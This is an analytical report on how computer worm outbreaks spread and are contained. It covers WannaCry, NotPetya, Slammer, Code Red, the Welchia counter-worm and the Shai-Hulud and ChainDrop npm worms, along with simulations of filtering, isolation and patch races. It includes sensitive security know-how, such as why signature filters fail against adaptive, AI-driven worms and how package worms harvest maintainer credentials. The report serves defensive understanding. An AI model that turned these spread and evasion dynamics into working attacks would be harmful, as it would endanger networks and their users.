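In 2017 Microsoft said that it knew of no Windows 10 customers infected by WannaCry. It credited newer security features, including anti-virus software that used machine learning and protections for the core of the operating system. Microsoft was promoting Windows 10 as an upgrade at the time, so it had an interest in making it look safer than older versions.

The claim that Windows 10 users were safe from WannaCry is plausible, since nearly all of the worm's victims ran Windows 7. The explanation that Windows 10's new features protected them is less certain, because the worm's code worked only on older systems. Most Windows 10 machines probably also had the March patch, since the system installs updates automatically. WannaCry is therefore weak evidence on whether the new features would stop a worm written for Windows 10.

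NotPetya is a slightly better test, because it could spread with passwords as well as exploits. Microsoft said that Windows 10 had "either fully prevented or mitigated" the attack, but that doesn't show how many machines the worm damaged. A breakdown of infections by operating system and patch status would answer much of this question, but Microsoft's announcements don't include one.

### Dividing a network

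Dividing a network means placing barriers between groups of machines and allowing only the connections they need. An accounts department, for example, may not need to connect directly to factory equipment. A worm can still infect every machine in one group, but it has to get through a barrier to reach the next.

Suppose each part of a large network has s machines, and a worm infects every machine in any part it enters. Let c be the chance that an infected machine carries the worm into another part before somebody cleans that machine. Each infected part then infects sc others on average. If sc is below 1, the outbreak ends after infecting about s/(1 − sc) machines.

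With 200 machines in each part and a c of 0.2 percent, each infected part infects an average of 0.4 others, and the average outbreak reaches 333 machines. With 400 machines in each part, each infects 0.8 others, and the average outbreak reaches 2,000. With 500, each infects one other, and the outbreak can keep growing. Smaller parts help because each holds fewer machines to infect and gives the worm fewer chances to spread to other parts.

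The barrier between private networks and the internet is the best evidence that protecting computers before a worm is released works. It kept WannaCry from reaching most of the computers vulnerable to it. NotPetya, which did not search the internet for new networks, stayed mostly in Ukraine.

Evidence about barriers within companies comes mostly from organisations where they were missing or failed. NotPetya disabled 70 to 90 percent of the computers in some organisations. Halstead and Righetti cite a trade magazine's report that WannaCry infected 90 percent of the systems at the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica. A fair test would compare similar companies with and without internal barriers, but there seems to be no such study. Companies that lose only a few dozen laptops are also unlikely to make the news.

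Barriers also have to let useful traffic through. A system that updates every computer needs access to every part of the network, and an administrator's password may work in all of them. An adaptive worm could look for such gaps and use them, which would raise c. In the example with 200 machines in each part, raising c from 0.2 to 0.5 percent is enough to reach the take-off threshold. The network would still be much safer than one with no barriers, but dividing it once without maintaining the barriers would not be enough.

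### More flaws and less time to fix them

Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) advises companies to prepare for an influx of patches as AI finds flaws faster. Its data come from 2025, before the latest models, but CyberScoop reports that the median number of flaws on CISA's list that an organisation had to patch had already risen from 11 in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

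A large worm needs a flaw in widely used software that lets it take control without anyone opening a file. Only a few of the extra flaws would be suitable, but if that fraction stays the same, attackers will have more of them to use as the total grows.

Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws first, which also produces more patches. The number may hardly matter to someone with automatic updates, since one update can include hundreds of fixes. Gkantsidis and colleagues counted 800 fixes in Service Pack 2, compared with eight to ten in a normal monthly release. But a company that tests patches before installing them has more to check each time.

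Fixes for software flaws are already falling behind. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* says some programmes for reporting flaws have closed because of the backlog. According to Abbasi, companies fixed 63.7 million cases in 2025 before CISA listed the flaw. That was 30 percent more than the year before, but the share of all cases they fixed this early fell from 16.6 to 12.1 percent.

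Verizon says AI is also shrinking the time attackers need to turn a published flaw into an exploit, from months to hours. Of the breaches it studied, 31 percent began with an exploited flaw, up from 20 percent the year before.

AI may not be the main cause of that increase. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that the researchers attributed it more to companies falling behind on patches, although they expected AI to make the problem worse. Companies were already patching too slowly before the latest models. Telecompetitor's *Verizon Data Breach Report* reports that, according to an earlier edition, companies took about 55 days to fix half of their critical flaws, while the median time for detecting mass attacks was five days.

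Owners who patch quickly lose the most protection when exploits arrive sooner. Suppose AI shortens the gap between patch and worm from 26 days, as with Blaster, to one day, as with Witty. If the number of unpatched machines halves every 25 days, the share still vulnerable when the worm is released doubles from 49 to 97 percent. If it halves every 4.4 days, as it did for Exchange, that share rises about fiftyfold, from 1.7 to 85 percent.

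Automatic updates work better, since more than 80 percent of the computers using them in 2006 no longer needed a new patch after about a day. Even that may be too slow, because in April 2026 attackers used one flaw less than ten hours after its disclosure. On the 2006 schedule, slightly under half of always-on machines would have checked for a patch by then. Vendors could make computers check more often, but computers that are turned off still couldn't install the patch.

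### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Halstead and Righetti expect a new AI capability to raise the risk of worms for the first two weeks to three months, and are unsure what happens after that. AI helps both sides find flaws, and it helps attackers write exploits and vendors write patches. They think it can do less to speed up the installation of patches, because that depends on people and company policies. Attackers can therefore use the time between a patch's release and its installation.

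In the longer run, developers can use AI to find flaws before releasing software, and attackers can't prevent this. Halstead and Righetti suggest that this would start to help after 6 to 12 months, as tested versions replace old ones. The overall effect depends on how many flaws AI keeps finding in software already in use, how much new software people write and how much of it developers check before release.

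The three-month limit looks too short for many companies. Halstead and Righetti base it on their judgement that 90 percent of machines get a patch for widely used software within two weeks to three months, though they acknowledge that good recent data is scarce. Their estimate is reasonable for Windows PCs but optimistic for the organisations in the Qualys data, where over a third of cases were still open after four weeks and no fix was expected for 9 percent.

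The argument also treats a new capability as a single event. If AI companies release better models every few months, the next period of higher risk can begin before the last one ends. The risk would then stay higher permanently, even if defenders eventually fixed every flaw that each model could find.

Fixing flaws before a worm is released protects more when attackers and defenders find the same ones. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, defenders find and fix 80, and attackers find ten. If the two searches are independent, each flaw the attackers find has a 20 percent chance of being one the defenders missed. The chance that attackers have at least one unfixed flaw is then 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. If both sides use similar models and find the easiest flaws first, all ten could already be fixed. Halstead and Righetti see reasons to expect more overlap with automation, but different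 models and instructions could reduce it.

Companies may be able to install patches faster than predicted. They delay partly because they have to test patches and find a time to restart machines, and AI could do some of the testing. Qualys argues for automating the whole process. That would save time, but a faulty patch could break many machines before anyone noticed, and an attacker who took over the update system could reach every machine it updates. NotPetya entered Ukrainian companies through a software update.

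Vetted defenders could also get unrestricted use of a new model before its public release. Halstead and Righetti asked experts about a four-month head start, and several doubted that it would be long enough. Four months is enough time to patch most Windows PCs, but Conficker still found many unpatched machines nearly three months after Microsoft's fix.

Halstead and Righetti point out that AI could make attacks easier relative to defence and still reduce the risk of worms, if the only attackers who benefit are states that don't want to release one. The risk could rise if the same tools reach many less careful people.

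All of this concerns flaws that a patch can fix. An adaptive worm could also exploit reused passwords and insecure settings, or newly published flaws, as the Toronto prototype did. Firewalls and internal barriers can still limit how many machines it reaches.

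## Stopping a worm while it spreads

Once a worm is loose, defenders can still block its traffic, isolate infected machines or hand out patches. Whether these measures work depends largely on reaction time and coverage. Reaction time is measured from the start of the outbreak, so it includes the time needed to notice the worm and tell everyone who has to act. Coverage is the share of the network that applies the measure. A filter achieves little if it starts within ten minutes but misses most of the worm's traffic, or if it covers the whole network but only starts the next morning.

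### How fast a countermeasure has to be

The standard study of both quantities is *Internet Quarantine* (2003), by Moore, Shannon and colleagues. They simulated a worm like Code Red spreading among 360,000 vulnerable machines in a space of 4.3 billion addresses, with each infected machine trying ten addresses a second. They ran every setting at least 100 times and reported a bad case instead of the average, defined as the infection level that 95 percent of runs stayed below. After four hours without any defence, the worm had infected 55 percent of the vulnerable machines on average, but up to 80 percent in the bad case.

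The study compared two measures, address blocking and traffic filtering. In address blocking, participants share a list of infected machines and drop all traffic from them. This requires no knowledge of the worm, but every newly infected machine has to be added to the list. Traffic filtering drops any message that contains the worm's signature, a pattern shared by all its copies. One signature works against every copy, including future ones, but someone has to identify it first.

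Address blocking kept infections below 1 percent after a day only if defenders reacted in under 20 minutes, even when every vulnerable machine took part in the defense. Filtering achieved the same result with a reaction time of up to two hours.

The 20 minutes follows from the take-off threshold. At ten attempts a second, the simulated worm's infection rate is about 3 per hour, so an infected machine finds a new victim every 20 minutes on average. Blocking its address after a time R ends its infectious life, which makes R0 equal to βR. That is below 1 only when R is under 20 minutes. With a reaction time of two hours, the worm infected every vulnerable machine within the day. (The real Code Red spread more slowly, which is why its limit was 33 minutes.)

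With filtering, the worm spreads freely until the filter starts and then stops everywhere, so the total number of infections depends on how far up the S-shaped curve it has got by then. If each infected machine initially infects 3 others per hour, an average outbreak from one machine takes 2.7 hours to reach 1 percent of 360,000 machines, and an unusually fast one takes about two hours.

Faster worms leave less time for address blocking or filtering. At 100 attempts a second, keeping infections to 10 percent required address blocking within 3 minutes or filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 attempts a second, filtering had to start within 2 minutes. For Slammer, which made 4,000 attempts a second and had 75,000 vulnerable machines to infect, the growth equation gives about 2 minutes for filtering and 14 seconds for address blocking.

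### How much of the network has to take part

Moore and colleagues then dropped the assumption that everyone takes part. They used the internet's routing table from the day of the Code Red outbreak, which listed 11,582 separately run networks, and matched 338,652 of the computers the worm had infected to those networks. They set the reaction time at two hours.

When the customers of three quarters of the networks filtered traffic at their own borders, the worm infected over 25 percent of vulnerable machines in a day. Filtering by the largest internet providers worked much better because they carry traffic between other networks. The ten largest were on 88 percent of the routes between vulnerable machines. When the 20 largest filtered traffic, the worm reached less than half of the vulnerable machines, and when the 40 largest did, it reached less than 5 percent.

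The 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18 percent against a worm making 100 attempts a second, however quickly they reacted. The paper attributes this to the 0.3 percent of routes between networks that they left open. Between individual machines, 1.1 percent of routes stayed open. If those routes were spread evenly, the worm's infection rate would fall from 30 per hour to 1.1 percent of that, and infections would double about every two hours, or eleven times in a day.

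These results are for an idealised system on a map from 2001. The simulation assumes that something detects the worm and produces a correct signature, which is a large part of the problem in practice. Large providers also can't filter traffic that stays inside a company's own network, where WannaCry and NotPetya did much of their damage.

### Blocking Slammer

Slammer was a nearly ideal target for filtering. Moore and colleagues explain that its messages were easy to recognise and went to a service that few people needed to reach across the internet, so the filters blocked almost no legitimate traffic. If the worm had attacked web servers or the domain name system, filtering could have done more harm than the worm.

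An hour was a fast response for people working in the middle of the night, but it was about 30 times too slow to limit the infection. The filters did ease the network congestion that the worm had caused.

John Kristoff, then a network operator at DePaul University in Chicago, describes the response in *Slammer* (2023), a retrospective on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry. A handful of infected machines had filled the university's whole connection to the internet. Private groups of operators identified the traffic almost immediately and recommended blocking it, but widespread disruption lasted many hours, until more networks had added filters and people had taken infected machines offline.

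Some large providers objected on principle to filtering, because they saw their job as delivering traffic, not inspecting it. Many made a temporary exception for Slammer. Providers therefore supplied some of the coverage needed in the simulation without any central authority ordering it, but they did so hours late. The Conficker Working Group later organised much more formal cooperation, but it had months to do so.

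Some of the Slammer filters became permanent. Twenty years later, Kristoff found signs of one at Northwestern University, but several weeks of recordings from about 300 internet-connected systems showed no trace of the worm. Permanent filters may have helped eliminate the worm, but patching and the replacement of old servers could have too.

### The WannaCry kill switch

WannaCry is the best-known case of an interrupted outbreak. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at Kryptos Logic who writes as MalwareTech, published his account, *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), the day after the outbreak began. Records of requests for the worm's web domain suggest that it started at about 08:00 UTC on 12 May 2017. At about 2:30 that afternoon, British time, Hutchins found reports of infections at hospitals across the UK. He got a copy of the worm from another researcher and ran it on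 a test system. The worm tried to contact a domain that nobody owned, so he registered it.

*Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino, Chief Executive Officer, Kryptos Logic* (2017) puts this discovery at about 10 a.m. US Eastern time (14:00 UTC), six hours after the worm started spreading. Halstead and Righetti say the worm ran for seven hours. Either would be a fast response for people, but Slammer would have finished spreading before anyone could begin to respond.

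Hutchins didn't know at first that he had stopped the worm. He had registered several thousand malware domains in the previous year, mainly to count infected machines and warn their owners. Early that evening a colleague told him, wrongly, that registering the domain had set off the encryption. Another researcher had just posted the opposite, so Hutchins ran the worm again. It did nothing while the domain was reachable but encrypted his test machine when he blocked the domain, which showed that registering it had stopped the worm. By Neino's timing, the switch had already been working for more than three hours.

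Hutchins thinks the worm's creators meant the check to detect whether the program was running on a researcher's test system, but implemented it badly. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) also mentions the theory that they wanted a way to stop the worm if they lost control of it. It argues that somebody was bound to register the domain, because researchers did this routinely. The registration was therefore less lucky than it looks. But it was lucky that registering the domain stopped the worm, since this normally only lets researchers observe malware.

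Every copy of that version checked the same domain, so registering it affected nearly all of them without any network operator having to cooperate. The switch didn't work on machines that couldn't reach the domain. Kryptos Logic reports that some firewall operators and internet providers may have blocked the domain, unwittingly putting the machines behind them at greater risk.

Relying on one domain also gave attackers a target. They repeatedly flooded Kryptos Logic's servers with traffic, in one case from a Mirai botnet, and the company thought WannaCry could have started doing damage again if the servers had failed in the first 48 hours. New versions of the worm appeared with different domains, which researchers quickly registered too. *WannaCry – New Kill-Switch, New Sinkhole* (2017), from the security company Check Point, describes one of these domains, which the company took over on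 15 May, when infected machines were contacting it about once a second. Nothing in the worm's design prevented someone from releasing a version without the domain check.

### What "16 million averted" counts

Two weeks after the outbreak, Kryptos Logic estimated that the kill switch had prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections. Some people have read this as the number of computers infected. For example, MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) says the worm spread to about 3 to 16 million computers.

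Kryptos Logic based the estimate on contacts with the domain. A machine contacted the domain once when the worm first ran, and again after a restart if the worm had installed itself. Kryptos Logic assumed one to three restarts a day and filtered out contacts that seemed to come from attacks on its servers. It treated the daily number of contacts from an address as a strong indication of how many affected machines shared that address. The 727,000 addresses in its log could therefore represent far more computers.

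But the count also included every reinfection of the same machine. If the worm reached two to three million machines after the switch took effect, as the same post estimates, each made roughly five to eight contacts on average. By December 2017, Kryptos Logic had counted about 900 million thwarted attacks, more than twice the roughly 400 million computers running Windows 8 or earlier. The company said this was a count of attempts.

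The figure also doesn't measure the damage avoided. Ransomware can encrypt an unprotected machine only once before the owner notices, so counting reinfections makes the figure too high. But the figure also leaves out the machines that the protected ones would have gone on to infect, and there is no good reason to think these errors cancel out.

Even the number of systems connecting in the first hour is uncertain. Hutchins told TechCentral that 5,000 or 6,000 were connecting when he registered the domain and that the number reached 200,000 within an hour. Kryptos Logic's analysis found about 100,000 addresses over the first two days. Machines sharing an address could explain the gap only if the live figure counted something other than addresses. The company also raised its estimate of how many machines the worm had hit before Hutchins registered the domain, from a few hundred thousand in May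 to between one and two million in Neino's testimony in June.

### Why WannaCry kept going

The kill switch stopped most of the encryption but did not remove the worm or fix the flaw it exploited. Machines infected before the kill switch's domain was registered still had a copy installed, which restarted whenever the computer did. Kryptos Logic found that this copy could keep trying to infect other machines, and a few such machines could keep an outbreak going indefinitely on a network full of unpatched computers.

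Vulnerable machines also kept appearing. Companies set up computers from old copies of Windows that lacked the patch, and the worm could reach them before their first update. Firewall changes exposed others. In July 2017, the domain received six million contacts from one American cloud provider in two days. By the end of the year, at least 250 organisations worth more than $1 billion had each contacted it over 1,000 times.

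The switch probably made this worse in one respect, because nothing visible happened to a newly infected machine and its owner had little reason to investigate. Kryptos Logic thought nobody was properly managing many of these systems, and warned that the next worm could get in the same way. Hutchins wrote in 2026 that anyone who puts a suitable listening server on the internet will still see WannaCry.

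### Disconnecting infected machines

Disconnecting computers works against any worm, whatever flaw it uses, and defenders have tried it in almost every outbreak. It helped against Code Red, but in 1988 it cut administrators off from the instructions for fixing the problem, and at the Ukrainian post office during NotPetya it came too late.

People usually take too long to decide how to stop a worm. MalwareTech describes how an alert in a typical company goes through analysts and managers before anyone acts, which can take days. It compares this with figures from the security company CrowdStrike, which show that criminals who broke into networks in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to reach a second machine or gain greater privileges, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. These intrusions were not worm outbreaks, but they are a useful test of the same defences.

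Hutchins argues for letting software isolate a machine, and lock the accounts used on it, as soon as certain reliable alarms go off. Most security products for company computers can already do this without generative AI. A false alarm stops an employee from working for a while, but staff can reconnect a computer much more easily than they can recover an encrypted network. Hutchins argues from experience and offers no measured comparison of companies that do and don't isolate machines automatically. The simulation supports the general point, because even a worm as slow as Code Red left only 20 minutes to respond, which is too short for a chain of human approvals.

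### Limiting new connections

A worm that tries random addresses often finds no machine there, whereas a normal computer contacts a modest number of new machines and gets an answer from most of them. In an experiment that Zhou and colleagues cite, only 0.4 percent of attempts to reach web servers at random addresses succeeded. A network can therefore slow down machines with many failed connections without knowing anything else about the worm.

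Moore and colleagues note that limiting every machine's new connections could slow a worm up to tenfold but would leave its growth exponential. With a tenfold slowdown, Slammer would have doubled every 85 seconds instead of every 8.5, and on the simple curve it would have needed almost half an hour to infect 90 percent of its victims instead of under three minutes. If only half the machines had the limit, the average infection rate would fall by just 45 percent and the doubling time would be about 15 seconds, so a limit built into each computer needs very wide adoption.

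Internet providers can instead apply limits at the edge of their own networks, an approach Zhou and colleagues develop. They point out that an earlier version, which counted the error messages returned after failed connections, could miss infected machines because many firewalls suppress those messages. Their version compares connection requests with successful replies. They tested its accuracy in simulations, not during an outbreak.

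Field evidence comes from DePaul, where Kristoff introduced "shielding filters", later known as network seat belts, after Slammer. A connection with a capacity of 100 megabits a second could send the outside world only 10 megabits a second of the type of traffic that Slammer used. An infected machine would hit the limit and become easy to identify. APNIC quotes Kristoff as saying that the filters worked well for a long time when staff maintained them properly, which they didn't always do. This is one operator's recollection, with no count of infections prevented, but it shows that ordinary users could tolerate such a limit.

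### Welchia, the counter-worm

In August 2003, somebody released Welchia, also known as Nachi, a worm meant to fight the Blaster worm. It entered machines through the same flaw as Blaster, removed Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. One network operator wrote in the mailing-list discussion *Santa Fe city government computers knocked out by worm* that Welchia sometimes replaced Blaster.

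It also caused disruption, because its search for machines flooded networks with traffic. To be of much use, a counter-worm has to spread at least as fast as the original, so it tends to put a similar load on networks. It also changes and restarts computers without their owners' consent, which is a crime in most countries whatever the author's intentions. A mistake in its code could damage machines that the first worm had never infected.

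### Racing a patch against a worm

A legitimate version of the same idea is to have computers pass a patch to one another. Shakkottai and Srikant compared this with having computers download the patch from a fixed group of servers, for a worm with Code Red's infection rate of 1.8 per hour and 360,000 potential victims.

A fixed set of servers can deliver only a constant number of patches an hour, while the worm grows exponentially. Even when each server could send patches 300 times as fast as an infected machine could spread the worm, about 200,000 machines were infected after seven hours. Clearing the worm took about 25 hours.

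When every patched machine helped distribute the patch, the patch and the worm both spread exponentially, and the faster one won. Let g be the rate at which the patch spreads divided by the worm's infection rate. For g above 1, the largest number of infected machines is on the order of N^(1/g). With g equal to 2, the model gives a peak of around 1,000 infections, and the worm spreads and is removed within about five hours. The same expression gives roughly 5,000 machines for a g of 1.5 and about 70 for a g of 3, so a modest increase in the patch's relative speed greatly reduces the peak.

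The model behind these numbers leaves out the hardest steps. It assumes that the patch exists while few machines are infected, that everyone hears about it quickly and that infected computers will accept it. After the Code Red outbreak, it took sixteen days for most owners to remove the flaw. Against Slammer, a g of 2 would have required the number of patched machines to double about every four seconds. Connection limits also raise g by slowing the worm, and Shakkottai and Srikant suggest combining them with patching.

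A warning is easier to distribute than a patch. *On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches* (Vojnovic and Ganesh, 2005) models a system in which dedicated servers alert one another. An alerted server filters the worm's traffic for the machines it protects and then gives them the patch. How far the worm spreads depends on the speeds of the worm, the alerts and the patch downloads. Other researchers have worked on alerts that contain a proof of the flaw, which a computer can check. Machines could then react within seconds to a warning from an unknown sender, and attackers couldn't easily use false alarms to shut down services.

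Defenders still have to detect a worm before they can send an alert. Shakkottai and Srikant estimate that reliably detecting a worm like Code Red within about 1.4 hours would require monitoring about 28,000 of the 360,000 vulnerable machines. Network telescopes avoid most of this difficulty for worms that try random addresses.

### Which machines to protect first

Knowing which machines matter most helps defenders who are short of time or staff. Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Network Resilience against Self-Propagating Malware Attacks*, tested ten defences using records of which computers communicated at a large retail company. They built six networks from these records, one for each type of traffic, each with between 1,912 and 620,096 machines. They simulated outbreaks from a random starting point, using the infection and recovery rates from their laboratory recordings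 of WannaCry.

On a network of 60,825 machines connected by remote logins, the worm infected 97 percent of machines when there were no defences. Securing the 50 best-connected machines, or 0.08 percent of the network, reduced this to 1 percent. On two networks several times larger, the best defences reduced infections to about 11 percent. Securing machines at random did little to break up the networks, because most machines had few connections.

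The result depends heavily on what counts as a connection. The researchers linked two computers if they had actually communicated, but WannaCry tried addresses on the local network whether or not the machines had ever been in contact. If the network lets any computer connect to any other, securing 50 hubs leaves the rest just as exposed to each other. The 1 percent figure therefore applies to a company that already blocks connections its computers don't use. The simulation also used the remote-login network, while WannaCry would have used the file-sharing one. The simulation is a reasonable guide to where an administrator should begin, but it doesn't show that securing 50 machines would have stopped the 2017 outbreak.

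### Design, luck and common signatures

Containment looks more promising in simulations than in real outbreaks, mainly because the countermeasure in a simulation starts automatically and on time. In real outbreaks, measures designed to contain a worm mostly limited its side effects, as the filters did with Slammer. Only the WannaCry kill switch stopped the damage from a large outbreak partway through, and it depended on a quirk in the attackers' own code.

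| Measure | How well it worked in real outbreaks | Time available against a fast worm | What the worm's copies must share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering traffic | By design, but too late to limit Slammer's spread | About two minutes for Slammer | A recognisable pattern |
| Registering a domain | Routine practice, lucky effect | Hours for WannaCry; none for Slammer | The same domain and a check that stops the worm |
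| Isolating infected machines | By design; often too slow when people decide | 14 seconds for Slammer | Nothing, if the machine's behaviour gives it away |
| Limiting connections | By design; one favourable campus account | Works from the start if already installed | A high rate of attempts |
| Counter-worm | Removed some Blaster infections and clogged networks | Must outrun the worm | The same flaw |
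| Distributing patches during the outbreak | Patching came too slowly for Code Red | Must outrun the worm | The same flaw |

Copies of a fixed-code worm run the same program and attack in the same way, so they will often share a signature, whether a person or an AI wrote the worm. An adaptive worm uses a model to choose what to send to each machine, so it may enter one through a reused password and the next through a software flaw. Its copies might have no common pattern that a filter could block without also blocking ordinary traffic. In the extreme case, which Moore and colleagues raised in a footnote about worms that keep changing their form, every infected machine needs its own signature, and filtering is no better than blocking addresses one at a time.

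For the simulated Code Red, that would cut the time available from two hours to 20 minutes. An adaptive worm that spends hours on each target would leave much more time, perhaps enough for people to isolate infected machines by hand.

Defenders have to find nearly all the infected machines to stop the outbreak. Suppose automatic isolation catches 80 percent of them almost at once and the rest stay active for ten days. If each active machine infects one other a day, the average infected machine causes two more infections, and the outbreak grows. If isolation catches 95 percent, the average falls to 0.5 and the outbreak dies out.

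## Worms in software package registries since 2025

Most of the worms described so far attacked a machine directly or arrived by email. Since 2025, several worms have spread through package registries, public libraries of ready-made code that programmers build into their own software. The largest is npm, which GitHub runs for JavaScript programmers. GitHub counts more than 30,000 packages published there every day. Packages usually depend on other packages, so installing one can bring in many that the programmer never chose.

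The people who publish packages are called maintainers. A worm can spread from one maintainer's packages to another's. When a machine installs an infected package, the worm searches that machine for a maintainer's publishing credentials. If it finds any, it uses them to release infected versions of that maintainer's packages.

### September 2025

The first large outbreak was called Shai-Hulud, after the sandworms in the novel *Dune*. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) dates the first notice to 14 September. The security company Socket disclosed it publicly a day later, according to CERT/CC's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025).

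Two government warnings published on 23 September gave very different counts of compromised packages. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) gave over 500, while the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) gave over 180. The larger number is probably a count of versions. Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* reports 195 packages and more than 500 malicious versions, because the worm often released several versions of the same package. GitHub, which operates npm, also wrote of removing "500+ compromised packages", so the confusion may have started there.

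### The morning of 24 November 2025

The second outbreak, Shai-Hulud 2.0, is much better documented because several victims published timelines. The first infected packages came from the open-source project AsyncAPI at 03:58 UTC, according to the project's account of the incident (Padhy, *Shai-Hulud*). Packages from the analytics company PostHog followed at 04:11.

At 05:00 UTC, nine on a Sunday evening in California, an automated system at Postman, which makes tools for programmers, downloaded the infected AsyncAPI code while building a piece of software. This required no human action. The system held a credential for publishing Postman's packages, and within fifteen minutes the worm had released three infected versions of each of 17 packages, according to Chehab's *Root Cause Analysis*. Staff noticed the odd releases three hours later and cancelled the credential 27 minutes after that.

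A researcher at the security company Aikido told AsyncAPI about its infection at 10:02, six hours after it began. The project cancelled its credentials at 10:42 and reported the infected packages to npm at 10:58, and npm removed them at 11:46. PostHog had deleted its infected versions by 09:30.

Postman has given conflicting accounts of its clean-up. Chehab writes that the infected packages were available for about six hours, but in his timeline npm removed the last of them at 15:56 UTC, nearly eleven hours after the infection. An earlier Postman statement gave 11:30 as the time of containment, which would fit the six hours. The timeline is probably more reliable because it explains the delay. Postman could withdraw 13 packages itself, but npm's rules prevented it from withdrawing four that other public packages depended on.

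Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) combined lists from several security companies and counted 796 infected packages in 1,092 versions. It recorded the last new one at 18:00 UTC, fourteen hours after the first.

Infected machines were unusually easy to count because the worm posted what it stole in public repositories (online project folders) on GitHub. Unit 42 (2025), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted more than 25,000 of these repositories under about 350 user accounts. Datadog found over 500 accounts. As counts of machines, the account figures are too low because the worm sometimes posted one victim's data under another's account, and the repository figure may be too high because an automated system that ran the same job repeatedly could create a new repository each time. *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* reports that Wiz retrieved about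 24,000 files describing infected systems, only half of them unique. A total above 12,000 systems seems reasonable, though many of those were temporary and existed for a single job.

### The waves of 2026

Unit 42 attributes several attacks in April and May 2026 to a group called TeamPCP. On 11 May the attackers released 84 infected versions of 42 packages in six minutes. By the end of the day the worm had reached 169 npm packages and some on PyPI, the Python package registry. On 19 May it infected 323 packages in about an hour.

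Another large wave, ChainDrop, began on 4 August with keyv, a small data-storage library that many other packages use. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) puts the first malicious release at 09:35 UTC. StepSecurity found the worm had spread to 433 more packages by 13:20.

| Outbreak | Packages (versions) | Recorded pace | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 195 (over 500) | No hourly figure | Briefly |
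| 24 November 2025 | 796 (1,092) | 17 packages in 15 minutes at one company | Datadog Security Labs; Chehab |
| 11 May 2026 | 169 (373) on npm | 42 packages in 6 minutes | Unit 42 |
| 19 May 2026 | 323 (639) | All in about an hour | Unit 42 |
| 4 August 2026 | More than 400 | 433 packages in under four hours | StepSecurity |

The August count is the least certain. Chainguard's *The keyv and cacheable npm Supply Chain Attack* found that trackers reported from 400 to over 2,200 "packages and artifacts", a figure that again mixes packages with versions.

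Many reports also give download figures. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) put the affected packages at a combined 2 billion downloads a month. This figure measures the packages' normal popularity. The number of infections must be far smaller, because many projects are set to use a specific version and would not have received the infected one.

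Later cases were small. In September 2026, Aikido found a known version of the worm in four package releases (Woollacott, 2026, *Is Shai-Hulud back?*). *ChainDrop supply chain attack injects credential-stealing worm into Tensorlake SDK* (Daws, 2026) reported a single infected version in October.

### A different shape of spread

A package worm spreads in steps, unlike Code Red, which grew smoothly. It can't spread until an infected package reaches a machine with a maintainer's usable credentials, but then it can within minutes infect everything that maintainer publishes. The 42 packages infected in six minutes on 11 May were one such step, so a doubling time calculated from them would be misleading.

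Average growth was slower over a longer period. ChainDrop went from about ten packages to more than 440 in three and three-quarter hours, doubling roughly every 41 minutes, while Code Red doubled every 23 to 26 minutes. *Shai-Hulud 2.0*, a blog post by the security company Seceon, reports about 1,000 new infections every half hour at the height of the November outbreak. That is about 33 a minute, compared with more than 2,000 a minute for Code Red at its peak.

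Like an email worm, a package worm has to wait at each step. It spreads only when an infected package is installed, but most installations are automated. Wiz estimated that only 23 percent of the November infections were on programmers' own computers. Most of the rest were on automated build systems, which run day and night.

The vulnerable population is also different, because the worm can spread further only through maintainers and build systems with credentials it can use. Nobody has published a count of those. Everyone else who installs an infected package can lose data but doesn't pass the worm on.

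Hubs matter much more in npm than in the email and company networks that Balthrop and colleagues measured. Two packages, one from Postman and one from AsyncAPI, accounted for over 60 percent of the November infections that Wiz could trace.

Suppose, using an invented ratio, that one download in 10,000 delivers the infected version to a new maintainer whose credentials the worm can use. The most popular package infected on 11 May had 12.7 million downloads a week, so it would reach 7.6 new maintainers an hour, or 38 if it stayed up for five hours. A package with 2,600 downloads a week would reach one about every four weeks. Somebody would have to remove the popular package within eight minutes to keep it from infecting more than one other maintainer on average.

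Defenders can use the same arithmetic. If each infected maintainer infects two others on average, and two packages cause 60 percent of those infections, removing those packages cuts the average to 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks.

### Removal by the registry

The operator of a central registry can delete an infected package for everybody at once. npm did this for AsyncAPI 48 minutes after the project's report. The operators of hundreds of separate networks each had to decide to install a filter against Slammer.

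The evidence that removal works is fairly good. Wiz shows new infections falling steeply during 24 November and credits the removals by PostHog, Postman, AsyncAPI and npm. However, Datadog places the peak early in the morning, so some of the slowing may have come before PostHog's deletions at 09:30, possibly because the worm had already used the best credentials within its reach.

In September 2025, GitHub also blocked new uploads that contained known traces of the worm. It wrote that the attack could have continued endlessly if it and maintainers had not acted. This is the registry operator's own judgement, and there is no comparison case to test it against. A changed version of the worm was spreading ten weeks later. Blocking known traces, like filtering network traffic by signature, can miss a changed worm.

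Removing a package from the registry doesn't remove it from machines that already have it. The worm infected an engineer's computer at the software company Trigger.dev at about 20:27 UTC on 24 November, more than eight hours after npm removed AsyncAPI's packages. The attacker was active within about two hours and began a destructive attack the next afternoon. Staff cut off the attacker's access nine minutes later but needed seven hours to restore the damaged work.

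Detection has become much faster, but with ChainDrop the delay came in acting on the warning. Socket flagged the first ChainDrop release within six minutes, according to ThreatCluster's *Keyv and Cacheable npm Packages Compromised with Malicious Payloads*. In November, AsyncAPI had gotten its warning after six hours. Yet 101 minutes after the first ChainDrop release, eight of the 11 malicious releases found by the security company Snyk were still the default versions, as HOL's *Keyv Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports.

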